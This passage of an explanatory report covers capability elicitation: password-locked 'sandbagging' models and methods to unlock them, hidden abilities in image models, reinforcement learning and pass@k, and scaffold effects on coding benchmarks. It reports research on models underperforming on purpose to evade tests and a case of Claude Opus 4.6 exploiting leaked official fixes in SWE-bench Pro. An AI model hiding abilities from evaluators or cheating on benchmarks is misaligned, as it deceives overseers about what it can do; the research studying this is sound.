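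Better prompts and tools make ordinary test failures rarer, but a model that underperforms whenever it detects a test may do so whichever ones the testers use. METR looked for signs of such underperformance in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by reading the model's written reasoning and comparing its score with its results on other benchmarks. It found none, but described its evidence as weak.

### Experiments with a known hidden ability

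Researchers can measure how well elicitation works only if they know what a model is hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues note that few natural cases are known, so they made their own. They fine-tuned a model on two kinds of example:

$$D_{\text{lock}}=\{(x,\,y_{\text{weak}})\}\ \cup\ \{(\text{password}+x+\text{password},\,y_{\text{strong}})\}.$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y_{\text{weak}}$ is a much weaker model's answer, and $y_{\text{strong}}$ is a strong model's answer. The resulting "password-locked" model performs well if the prompt contains the password and otherwise imitates the weak model. The researchers then try to recover the good performance without the password, using the score with the password as the target.

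Fine-tuning locked models on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. This makes sense because a choice among four options conveys at most two bits of information, while a full solution conveys far more. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even if those had different passwords.

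The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Training on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level, but often left them far below the target no matter how many examples they trained on. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, even good reference answers left a large gap, probably because the model could not imitate them well.

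Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with a score for each answer and no examples to copy. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the performance on programming and code criticism. It worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely produced correct answers to reinforce.

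In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues made the hidden ability harder to recover by adding circuit-breaking to some password-locked models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which uses the same kind of model, explains that this training changes the model's internal representations as well as its output when the password is absent. Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from models with and without circuit-breaking, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model, so a team limited to prompting would have missed its hidden ability.

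An evaluator can try to recover a suppressed ability by prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model continue. In the 2026 experiments, prefilling partially recovered such an ability without any training or worked examples, and combining techniques also helped.

Taylor and colleagues turned the exercise into a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and the other team had to identify those two. The second team classified one of the five models correctly by reading transcripts, trying prompts and monitoring internal signals. Once allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task fully restored the performance of both underperforming models, but the researchers established this for one of them only after the game.

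At first the team relied mainly on transcripts and prompts. The other side had trained odd habits into some of the models, such as overusing double negatives, which made harmless models look suspicious. Once the team was allowed to train the models, it did not have time to train one of the harmless ones, or to train any model on the hacking exercises where one of the underperforming models was hiding its ability. More time would not have prevented every mistake, because harmless models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions after a single demonstration. Most models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, but the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves. One of the underperforming models gained about 35 points on hacking exercises, although the password restored only 13, so the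 demonstration must have done more than restore the hidden ability.

### Abilities that form before ordinary prompts reach them

A model can also have an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out, even when no one trained it to hide that ability. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. They also tried exaggerating the colour in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7), and strengthening the signal for "blue" inside the model. Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps.

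Neither intervention worked before that point. If the interventions had supplied the ability themselves, they should have worked earlier. The researchers also put the finished model's prompt-processing component into earlier versions of the model. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same stage of training as the interventions. So the model could apparently draw small blue circles before it had learned to connect that ability to the prompt. An evaluator who tested one of these models at 7,000 steps with ordinary prompts would have reported that the ability was missing.

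An image model trained on photographs of celebrities still failed to produce women wearing hats from ordinary prompts after two million training steps, but changing its internal activity directly produced such images. These are simple image models, and Park and colleagues only hypothesise that the pattern holds for generative models in general.

The modular-addition networks, in which memorised answers masked a general method, show a related delay that researchers call "grokking". Park and colleagues point out that internal measures of such networks show gradual progress towards a solution before the test score rises. In their own models, the ability appeared suddenly even at the internal level. A developer who monitored the internals might get an early warning in cases of grokking, but in models like Park and colleagues' could only learn of the ability sooner than a user would.

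### How far the results carry over

A password is an unusually simple reason for a model to fail. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that natural abilities may depend on context in much more complicated ways. They cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, which few evaluators would have thought to check. Their own models had also just been trained on good answers to the task, which probably made the hidden behaviour easier to bring out than it would be in a natural case.

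To test whether it matters when a lock is added, researchers trained tiny models from scratch with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that acquired the lock through later fine-tuning, but still not much. The results with circuit-broken models also suggest that a method that works against one kind of lock may not work against another. However, many natural failures are probably easier to fix than any lock, because nobody designed them to resist being fixed. GPT-4o's blank spaces, for example, needed only better error handling.

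Taylor and colleagues had only two underperforming models in their final game. A method that restored the performance of both could still fail on as many as 78% of such models, at the usual 95% confidence level. This calculation also assumes that the next model resembles those two.

Fine-tuning is the best single method in these experiments, but its result is still only a lower bound on the capability stock. The best score an evaluator finds with budget $b$, $\hat S(b)$, may be lower than $S(b)$, the best score possible with that budget. A malicious user with a smaller budget is limited by $S(b)$, not by $\hat S(b)$, and may think of something the evaluator missed. Treating the evaluator's score as a ceiling assumes that the evaluator searched at least as well as any user will. Many evaluators add a safety margin because they cannot be sure of that.

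The assumption is more plausible if the evaluator has good demonstrations, allows for tools and scaffolds as well as training, and has recovered hidden abilities from a variety of test models. It is weakest for tasks that no person can do. For example, nobody could have shown a model how to prove the Riemann hypothesis until Alpöge and Claude found their proof. Reinforcement learning with an automatic proof checker would still have been possible, but it only works if some attempts succeed or earn a score for partial progress. If every attempt scores zero, the evaluator cannot tell whether the ability is hidden or absent.

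## Abilities released by further training

Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models not to show an ability they had. A model fresh from pre-training can also have abilities that go unseen, without anyone intending it, because it treats a request as text to continue. Developers use post-training to fix this. Two kinds of post-training, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning for reasoning, led to the best-known jumps in what people could get from language models.

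### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could already translate, summarise and answer questions. To use these abilities, people usually put a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), so that the answer they wanted was the natural continuation.

OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions and trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a second model scored each output by predicting how much people would like it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) calls the result InstructGPT. People preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt, the figure fell to 71%. An even split would be 50%, so the examples in the prompt removed about two-fifths of InstructGPT's lead without further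 training.

People preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The smaller model is unlikely to have known more, but it followed the instructions in the prompt, and that mattered more for the kinds of request OpenAI's customers sent. Analytics India Magazine reported that OpenAI said InstructGPT "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had.

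Users of OpenAI's programming interface had test versions of InstructGPT for more than a year before its full release. Most other people could first see the change on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a similarly trained model with a free chat interface. They saw two and a half years of progress all at once. Some of that progress was in the underlying model, because ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3. The history alone therefore can't show how much of the jump came from post-training.

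### GPT-4 before and after post-training

METR made a cleaner comparison in 2024 between GPT-4 straight after pre-training and the version OpenAI released. The test had 195 tasks in 12 families. Agents had to repair faulty servers, solve programming puzzles, copy a simple web game, answer science questions with a browser, and make rough numerical estimates. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, enough for success rates to level off.

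The pre-trained model completed 5% of the tasks (±2 points) with a basic scaffold that let it run commands, even though METR had put a demonstration of agent behaviour in its prompt. The June 2023 release completed 30% (±6 points) with the same scaffold. That gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work. It switched to OpenAI's format for tool calls and added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. It also trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings and used it to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. Together, these changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to get dramatic gains from a model after competent fine-tuning for agent work, though it expected substantial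 room for improvement to remain.

The 25-point gap probably overestimates somewhat how much post-training added. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pre-trained model. It had also kept some task families only after an agent built on the newer GPT-4 Turbo succeeded at them, which may exaggerate differences between models of roughly that level. The 8-point gain may be an underestimate, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface and skipped some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. The gap between a pre-trained model and its post-trained version also depends on the task.

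GPT-4's capability stock on these tasks was at least 5% with a budget of two days of prompting, and at least 30% with a budget that covered OpenAI's post-training.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A rise from 5% to 30% on agent tasks and a rise from 50% to 85% in human preference are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such improvements into a common unit, the extra training compute that would have bought the same improvement. One takes a model trained with compute $C$, measures its score with the enhancement, and estimates the compute $C'$ at which a model without the enhancement would reach that score. Then

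$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}.$$

The estimate of compute-equivalent gain is often a lower bound. For instance, researchers fine-tuned a model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, and it beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20.

Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The AI Security Institute also cites a range of 5 to 20 for elicitation in general. Fine-tuning for these enhancements typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, so many people besides the developer could do it. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model's abilities become dangerous.

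InstructGPT's estimated gain varied widely by task. It was equivalent to more than 3,900 times the training compute at following instructions and more than 130 times on some other language benchmarks, but many benchmarks showed no gain. The 3,900 figure mostly means that more pre-training is a very inefficient way to get a model to follow instructions. It doesn't mean that InstructGPT was generally as capable as a GPT-3 trained with 3,900 times the compute.

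Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The figures leave out staff time, and nobody knew how well the gains would combine or how they would change with larger models.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Earlier models could also reason in steps, and Davidson and colleagues had already estimated the gain from just prompting a model to think "step by step" at more than 9 on many benchmarks.

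The new ingredient was large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks each final answer against the known solution, or runs the tests if the answer is code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, the model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt gets the value

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive value more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, those two get about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, they all equal the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

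Users saw a model that paused, sometimes for a long time, and then did much better at mathematics and programming. On other tasks the improvement was harder to see, as in METR's first tests of o1-preview. DeepSeek's most direct experiment, R1-Zero, applied reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning on worked examples. Its answers grew longer during training and its mathematics was strong, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. When DeepSeek made R1, it therefore trained the model on some example solutions before reinforcement learning.

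Both companies trained their models in mathematics using a reward that depended only on whether an answer was right, rather than teaching them in the ordinary sense. The models may have learned new ways to reason from that signal, or they may have learned to do reliably what they already did occasionally.

### Many attempts from the earlier model

One way to find out is to give the earlier model more attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, it fails with probability $1-p$. All of $k$ independent attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

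$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=2\%$, one attempt succeeds 2% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeds 87% of the time.

A benchmark's pass@k is the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over its problems, so a model can lead on one attempt and trail on many. For example, suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time before training, and afterward always solves 80 of them and never solves the other 20. Training raises the single-attempt score from 2% to 80%. But the earlier model catches up at about 80 attempts, and at 100 it leads by 87% to 80%.

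*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports curves of roughly this shape in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. In another run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

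Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a base model more likely to use reasoning it already has, but also loses some of that reasoning. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised the score however many attempts the model was given, as one would expect if it taught the model something new.

### Stricter scoring

A model that guesses often enough will sometimes get the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand. Of 25 very hard school-level problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning, as did five of six AIME problems. Programs that pass all their tests are hard to guess, and the curves for programming looked the same as those for math.

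In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They counted an attempt only if another AI model judged the reasoning correct as well as the answer. This time the trained model stayed ahead through 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is better evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva. The judge was a small model that sometimes gave inconsistent verdicts, though the researchers ran it several times on each solution and checked some verdicts by hand.

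The two results are partly compatible. Yue and colleagues showed that the base model's attempts at a few hard problems include sound solutions, while Wen and colleagues showed that checking only final answers overstates how often the model finds them. Stricter scoring shrinks the base model's lead and seems to reverse it on the hardest recent problems.

### Longer and broader training

Another reply was that the training had stopped too soon. Wen and colleagues report that the developers of ProRL, a method that trains for thousands of steps on many kinds of task, suspected that earlier runs had ended before the models could explore. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*. Early training reinforces good moves the model already makes often, but doesn't make better, rarer moves more likely. Once the common moves are about as likely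 as they can get, an occasional success with a rare move can start to make that move more likely.

Longer training let ProRL models solve some new problems, but they lost the ability to solve a larger number. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared these models with their base model, using up to 16,384 attempts per question. One of them solved 48 questions that the base never solved, but failed on 175 that the base did solve. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the trained model was right 96% of the time on one attempt, against 12% for the base, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting puzzle, the trained model scored 28% on one attempt, against 4% for the base, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the base scored 40%.

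Liu, Lu and colleagues' *BroRL* (2025), which shares six of ProRL's eight authors, increases the number of attempts per problem instead of the number of training steps. The ProRL model had stopped improving after about 3,000 steps with 16 attempts per problem, but it began to improve again with 512. One possible reason is that a larger group of attempts is more likely to include a success on a hard problem. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, and a group of 512 has about a 40% chance. Some apparent limits of reinforcement learning may therefore come from using too few attempts per problem.

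A model can also learn to solve new problems while the total number it can solve falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed 256 times. A fair number became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success so far, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. But a model could fail a problem 256 times with a success rate of up to about 1.2%, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems.

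*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) corrects for that kind of luck by also counting problems that only the starting model solves. Yang compared 20 publicly released models with the models they were trained from and split each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often once finished, and solving problems the starting model got wrong in all eight tries. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. With tight token limits, most of the change came from finishing in time. On problems where the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44% with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens.

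All 20 starting models could already write long reasoning, so there may have been less left for reinforcement learning to add. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning straight from a pre-training checkpoint raised pass@32 as well as pass@1. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. Both results give some support to the view that training adds abilities, but neither study used enough attempts to confirm it, since Yue and colleagues often found that the base model caught up only with more attempts than that.

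### Problems with no successes at all

The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks where the base model never succeeds. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for a puzzle game about sorting robots, so that no solutions could be in the training data. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve the model, because every attempt in a group scored zero.

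The model then received partial credit for each test that its program passed. Training on partial credit alone stalled with almost no complete solutions, but it gave the model a better starting point. After the reward was switched back to complete solutions only, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. An evaluator who had seen only the 12,800 failures would have had good reason to conclude that the model lacked the ability.

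Other experiments suggest when this can work. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. They also tried reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, a range they call the "edge of competence", where the models succeeded only occasionally. This raised pass@128 on longer problems too, by up to 42 points.

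In Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models that could reliably perform every step of a solution sometimes failed to learn to combine them, because they never produced a complete solution during training. Giving the models a modest number of worked examples of combining the steps fixed this, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

In these studies, success often depended on something besides the final reward, such as partial credit, worked examples or a careful choice of problems. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can help create an ability, but that the credit belongs to the whole process, including any search or new information. The robot puzzles seem to support this, since the same algorithm failed or succeeded depending on what it rewarded.

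Overall, the evidence suggests that further training mainly makes the models people have released and tested more reliable, though it may also add new abilities under favourable conditions. Nearly all of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the balance could differ in the much larger models that leading companies train.

### The value of a rare success

Training that raises a success rate from 2% to 80% matters a great deal to someone using a product, whether or not the ability is new. A hundred attempts by the base model probably include a right answer, but the user still has to find it. An attempt picked at random still has only a 2% chance of being right, and choosing the most common answer fails if some wrong answer turns up more often than the right one.

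Even a fairly good checker may not reliably pick out the right answers. Suppose a model gets two in 100 attempts right on average, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it will accept about two right answers and five wrong ones, so only about 29% of the accepted answers are right. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to study the limits of a model's reasoning, not its practical usefulness.

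A checker can be worth its cost, though. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a trained checker, which picks the best of 100 answers, improved performance on a mathematics benchmark as much as using more than 26 times the training compute would have. It also multiplied the cost of running the model by about 200. Reinforcement learning moves most of that cost to training, where it is incurred once and the right answers are known. The user then gets a good answer on the first attempt, without a checker.

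### The stock before training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing successes reliable, the base model's capability stock was already high, provided it could use many attempts and a good checker. Much of that capability may remain unreleased even after training. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms and found that the trained models' single-attempt scores were more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. An outsider with the base model and enough computation could therefore beat the finished product's first answer on problems where answers are easy to check.

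If training creates an ability, an evaluator who only samples the base model will miss it, even with as many attempts as is practical. The robot-puzzle model's stock was close to zero with a budget of 128 attempts per puzzle, but close to 100% with a budget that covered designing and running the staged training.

The same difference affects forecasts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports that base models with a higher pass@k generally had a higher pass@k after reinforcement learning, so a developer could predict the result of a training run by sampling the base model many times, which takes less compute than the training. This should work well where training mostly adds reliability. On problems the base model never solves, the forecast will be zero, which may be as far off as it was for the robot puzzles.

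## Gains from the software around the model

Someone who can't retrain a model can still change its scaffold, the software around the model. The benefit varies widely across published tests. In some, a new scaffold nearly doubled a model's score, while in others an elaborate commercial scaffold did no better than a simple loop.

### What happens on each turn

A language model retains nothing between turns, so the scaffold has to assemble, on every turn, everything the model will read. For the invoicing bug, that would be the standing instructions, the employee's complaint, a list of tools, and a record of the files opened and commands run so far.

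The tools determine what the model can do next. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compares several scaffolds with different tools. One, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Another, OpenCode, adds tools for reading, searching and editing files and has no such limit. A test suite that takes a minute would finish in OpenCode, but it would finish in mini-swe-agent only if the model ran it in the background.

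Next, the scaffold has to parse the model's output, which may be a command, a final answer or something it can't read. A missing quotation mark can make a sensible command unreadable. One scaffold might end the run there, while another returns an error message and lets the model retry.

The record of past turns grows until the scaffold has to shorten it by dropping old material or replacing it with a summary. If the summary leaves out a useful fact, such as that only customers abroad have complained, the model may waste many turns rediscovering it.

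The scaffold also controls when the model stops working. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a scaffold that tells the model after every turn how many tokens it has left and makes it submit whatever it has once it exceeds the limit. Other scaffolds accept the model's first answer, or accept an answer only if it passes a check.

Some scaffolds call the model several times per turn. METR uses a simple loop called ReAct, which takes one action and shows the model the result. It also uses a more complicated scaffold called Triframe, in which one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated action.

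### A failure with two explanations

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench, a set of software repair tests. One of its tasks is to fix how Ansible, a program for managing servers, handles a method of scrambling passwords. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports that a text search easily finds the high-level functions involved, and that most agents stopped there. The fix belonged in a low-level function that one of the tests called directly. An evaluator who saw only the failed test and a change in the wrong place could reasonably conclude that the model didn't understand the code.

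Joobandi instead blames the search. Auggie, an agent from Joobandi's company Augment, searches an index of the code by meaning as well as by keyword, and it found the low-level function. But Augment is describing its own product, and a better model might have kept looking with the same text search. An evaluator could check whether search was the problem by giving the failing model the right file and seeing whether it wrote a correct fix.

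Dan and colleagues found a clearer scaffold fault in 13 of their runs. Two scaffolds supplied one version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, while the grading software used another. When an agent rebuilt a component with the scaffold's version, the grader crashed and the run counted as a failure.

A scaffold can also make a model look better than it is. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a data-collection benchmark on which two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100. A script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result, which were the skills the benchmark was supposed to test. The scorer also never compared the submitted data with the true data. After the researchers corrected both faults, eight models that had scored almost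 the same ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Evidence for large effects

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold often matters more than the model when leading models of similar ability do long tasks. One of their main examples is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.

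The lower figure comes from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, with a margin of plus or minus 3.6 points. Quesma (2026) lists the higher figure as self-reported. Joobandi and the Center for AI Safety tested the same model on the same public set of tasks in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

| Scaffold for Opus 4.5 | Who reported the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent (standard) | Scale Labs | 45.9% |
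| Claude Code | Joobandi | 49.8% |
| Cursor | Joobandi | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 (command line only) | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Auggie | Joobandi | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | Self-reported, in Quesma | 55.4% |

The two scores for Claude Code differ by more than five points, so most of the 9.5-point gap could come from differences in how people ran the test. A bare command line also did about as well as two of the commercial products. The scaffold probably affects Opus 4.5's score on this benchmark, but by less than the usual comparison suggests.

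The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many models in shared scaffolds, has found much bigger differences. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that on a small subset of SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, which is designed for such tasks, and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and OpenAI's o4-mini fell by nearly 48 points. The leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page lists entries based on a single run, but chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large in the same direction.

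*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison on general-assistant questions that require browsing the web and reading files. It tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The largest gap between scaffolds was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. The model scored 56% in a ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold that split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

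That figure leaves out attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. Counting them as wrong answers makes the gap 14 points. Neither figure is obviously right, because the fault occurred during web fetching and the excluded attempts may not have been typical. The ReAct loop also had different tools, including a web browser in place of a search tool. The other two scaffolds had identical tools and helped Opus by similar amounts, so the tools may account for much of the gap. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which might otherwise have replaced some of the planning that the scaffolds supplied.

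### Evidence for small effects

In February 2026 METR reported time horizons for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared them with results from its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code barely changed the result.

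METR concluded that Claude Code and Codex don't make a huge difference to the time horizon, but it didn't rule out a smaller one. Its versions of both products were still somewhat rough, and it thought that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might help moderately.

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run passed, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was variation from run to run.

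| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of scaffold had a larger effect on cost. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent as in Pi. The Belgian research centre imec found a similar difference in cost when it compared two models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* reports that one of the models solved 32 or 33 of 64 tasks in every scaffold, but cost about twice as much to run in Claude Code or Pi as in Codex.

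### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the units. If $p_h$ is the average pass rate with scaffold $h$, and $\bar p$ is the pass rate over all runs, the scaffold's share of the variation is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_h(p_h)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

For two scaffolds that score 45% and 55%, this is $0.05^2/0.25$, or 1%. A ten-point gap therefore looks negligible by this measure, even though most users would care about it.

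Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three models with three scaffolds and found that changing the scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance in scores as changing the model. By the measure above, their scaffolds explain only about 0.7% of the variation between runs, which is not far from 0.3%. The studies differ more in the models they chose. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, whereas Dan and colleagues included Inkling, which was clearly weaker than their other two. Two of Dan and colleagues' models also scored near 100%, where no scaffold could add much.

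Weak baselines probably explain many of the largest gaps. In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the simplest scaffold never shortened the record or retried a failed command, and replacing it with the fullest one raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points. Two studies of GPT-5 show the same effect. CAIS found that the model scored about 25 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a bare command line, while METR found Codex no better than Triframe. The tasks were different, but the simplest explanation is that Terminus-2 is a poor fit for GPT-5, while Codex and Triframe are both competent scaffolds.

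The scaffold's effect also varies with the model's generation, though not always in the same direction. The advantage of Codex over Terminus-2 shrank from about 25 points for GPT-5 to 4 for GPT-5.4, but it was still 12 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 15 for GPT-5.4 nano. Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, this held on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for the smallest model to 3 for the largest, but on the harder questions the largest model had the largest gap.

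Claude Code and Codex are made for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. METR's result is therefore better evidence about unattended work than about what a programmer gets from these products.

Small samples add noise. On imec's 64 tasks, the other model's best and worst scaffolds were 8 points apart, or five tasks. With a pass rate near 50%, the margin of error on each score is about 12 points.

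Scaffolds can also differ in how easily they let a model cheat. The original SWE-bench Pro files included each project's later history, including the official fix. Morph describes a report that Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this in 21 of 100 tasks in mini-swe-agent. SWE-Agent hid the history from the list of files. CAIS and Dan and colleagues blocked this exploit, but in comparisons of older scores, a scaffold may seem better only because it made the fix easier to find.

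### The rise of coding agents

Coding agents became much more useful between 2025 and early 2026. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a speaker describes a spike in ability and says the agents were "starting to just work". By mid-2026, Amplifying listed more than 5 million weekly Codex users and an estimated 12.5 million public code changes attributed to Claude. Both the models and the scaffolds improved during this period.

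The best evidence for separating gains from the software from gains from the model comes from CORE-Bench, which requires agents to reproduce results from scientific papers using the original code and data. In December 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, with scores for four models in both Claude Code and the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent.

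| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Switching from Sonnet 4 in CORE-Agent to Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code raises the score by 29 points. Changing only the model adds 11 points and changing only the scaffold adds 14, so the other 4 require both changes. Switching from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 with the same scaffold change raises the score by 45 points. The model alone adds 9 and the scaffold alone adds 14, so the other 22, about half the gain, require both. Someone who upgraded from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 but kept CORE-Agent would have seen the score fall by 9 points.

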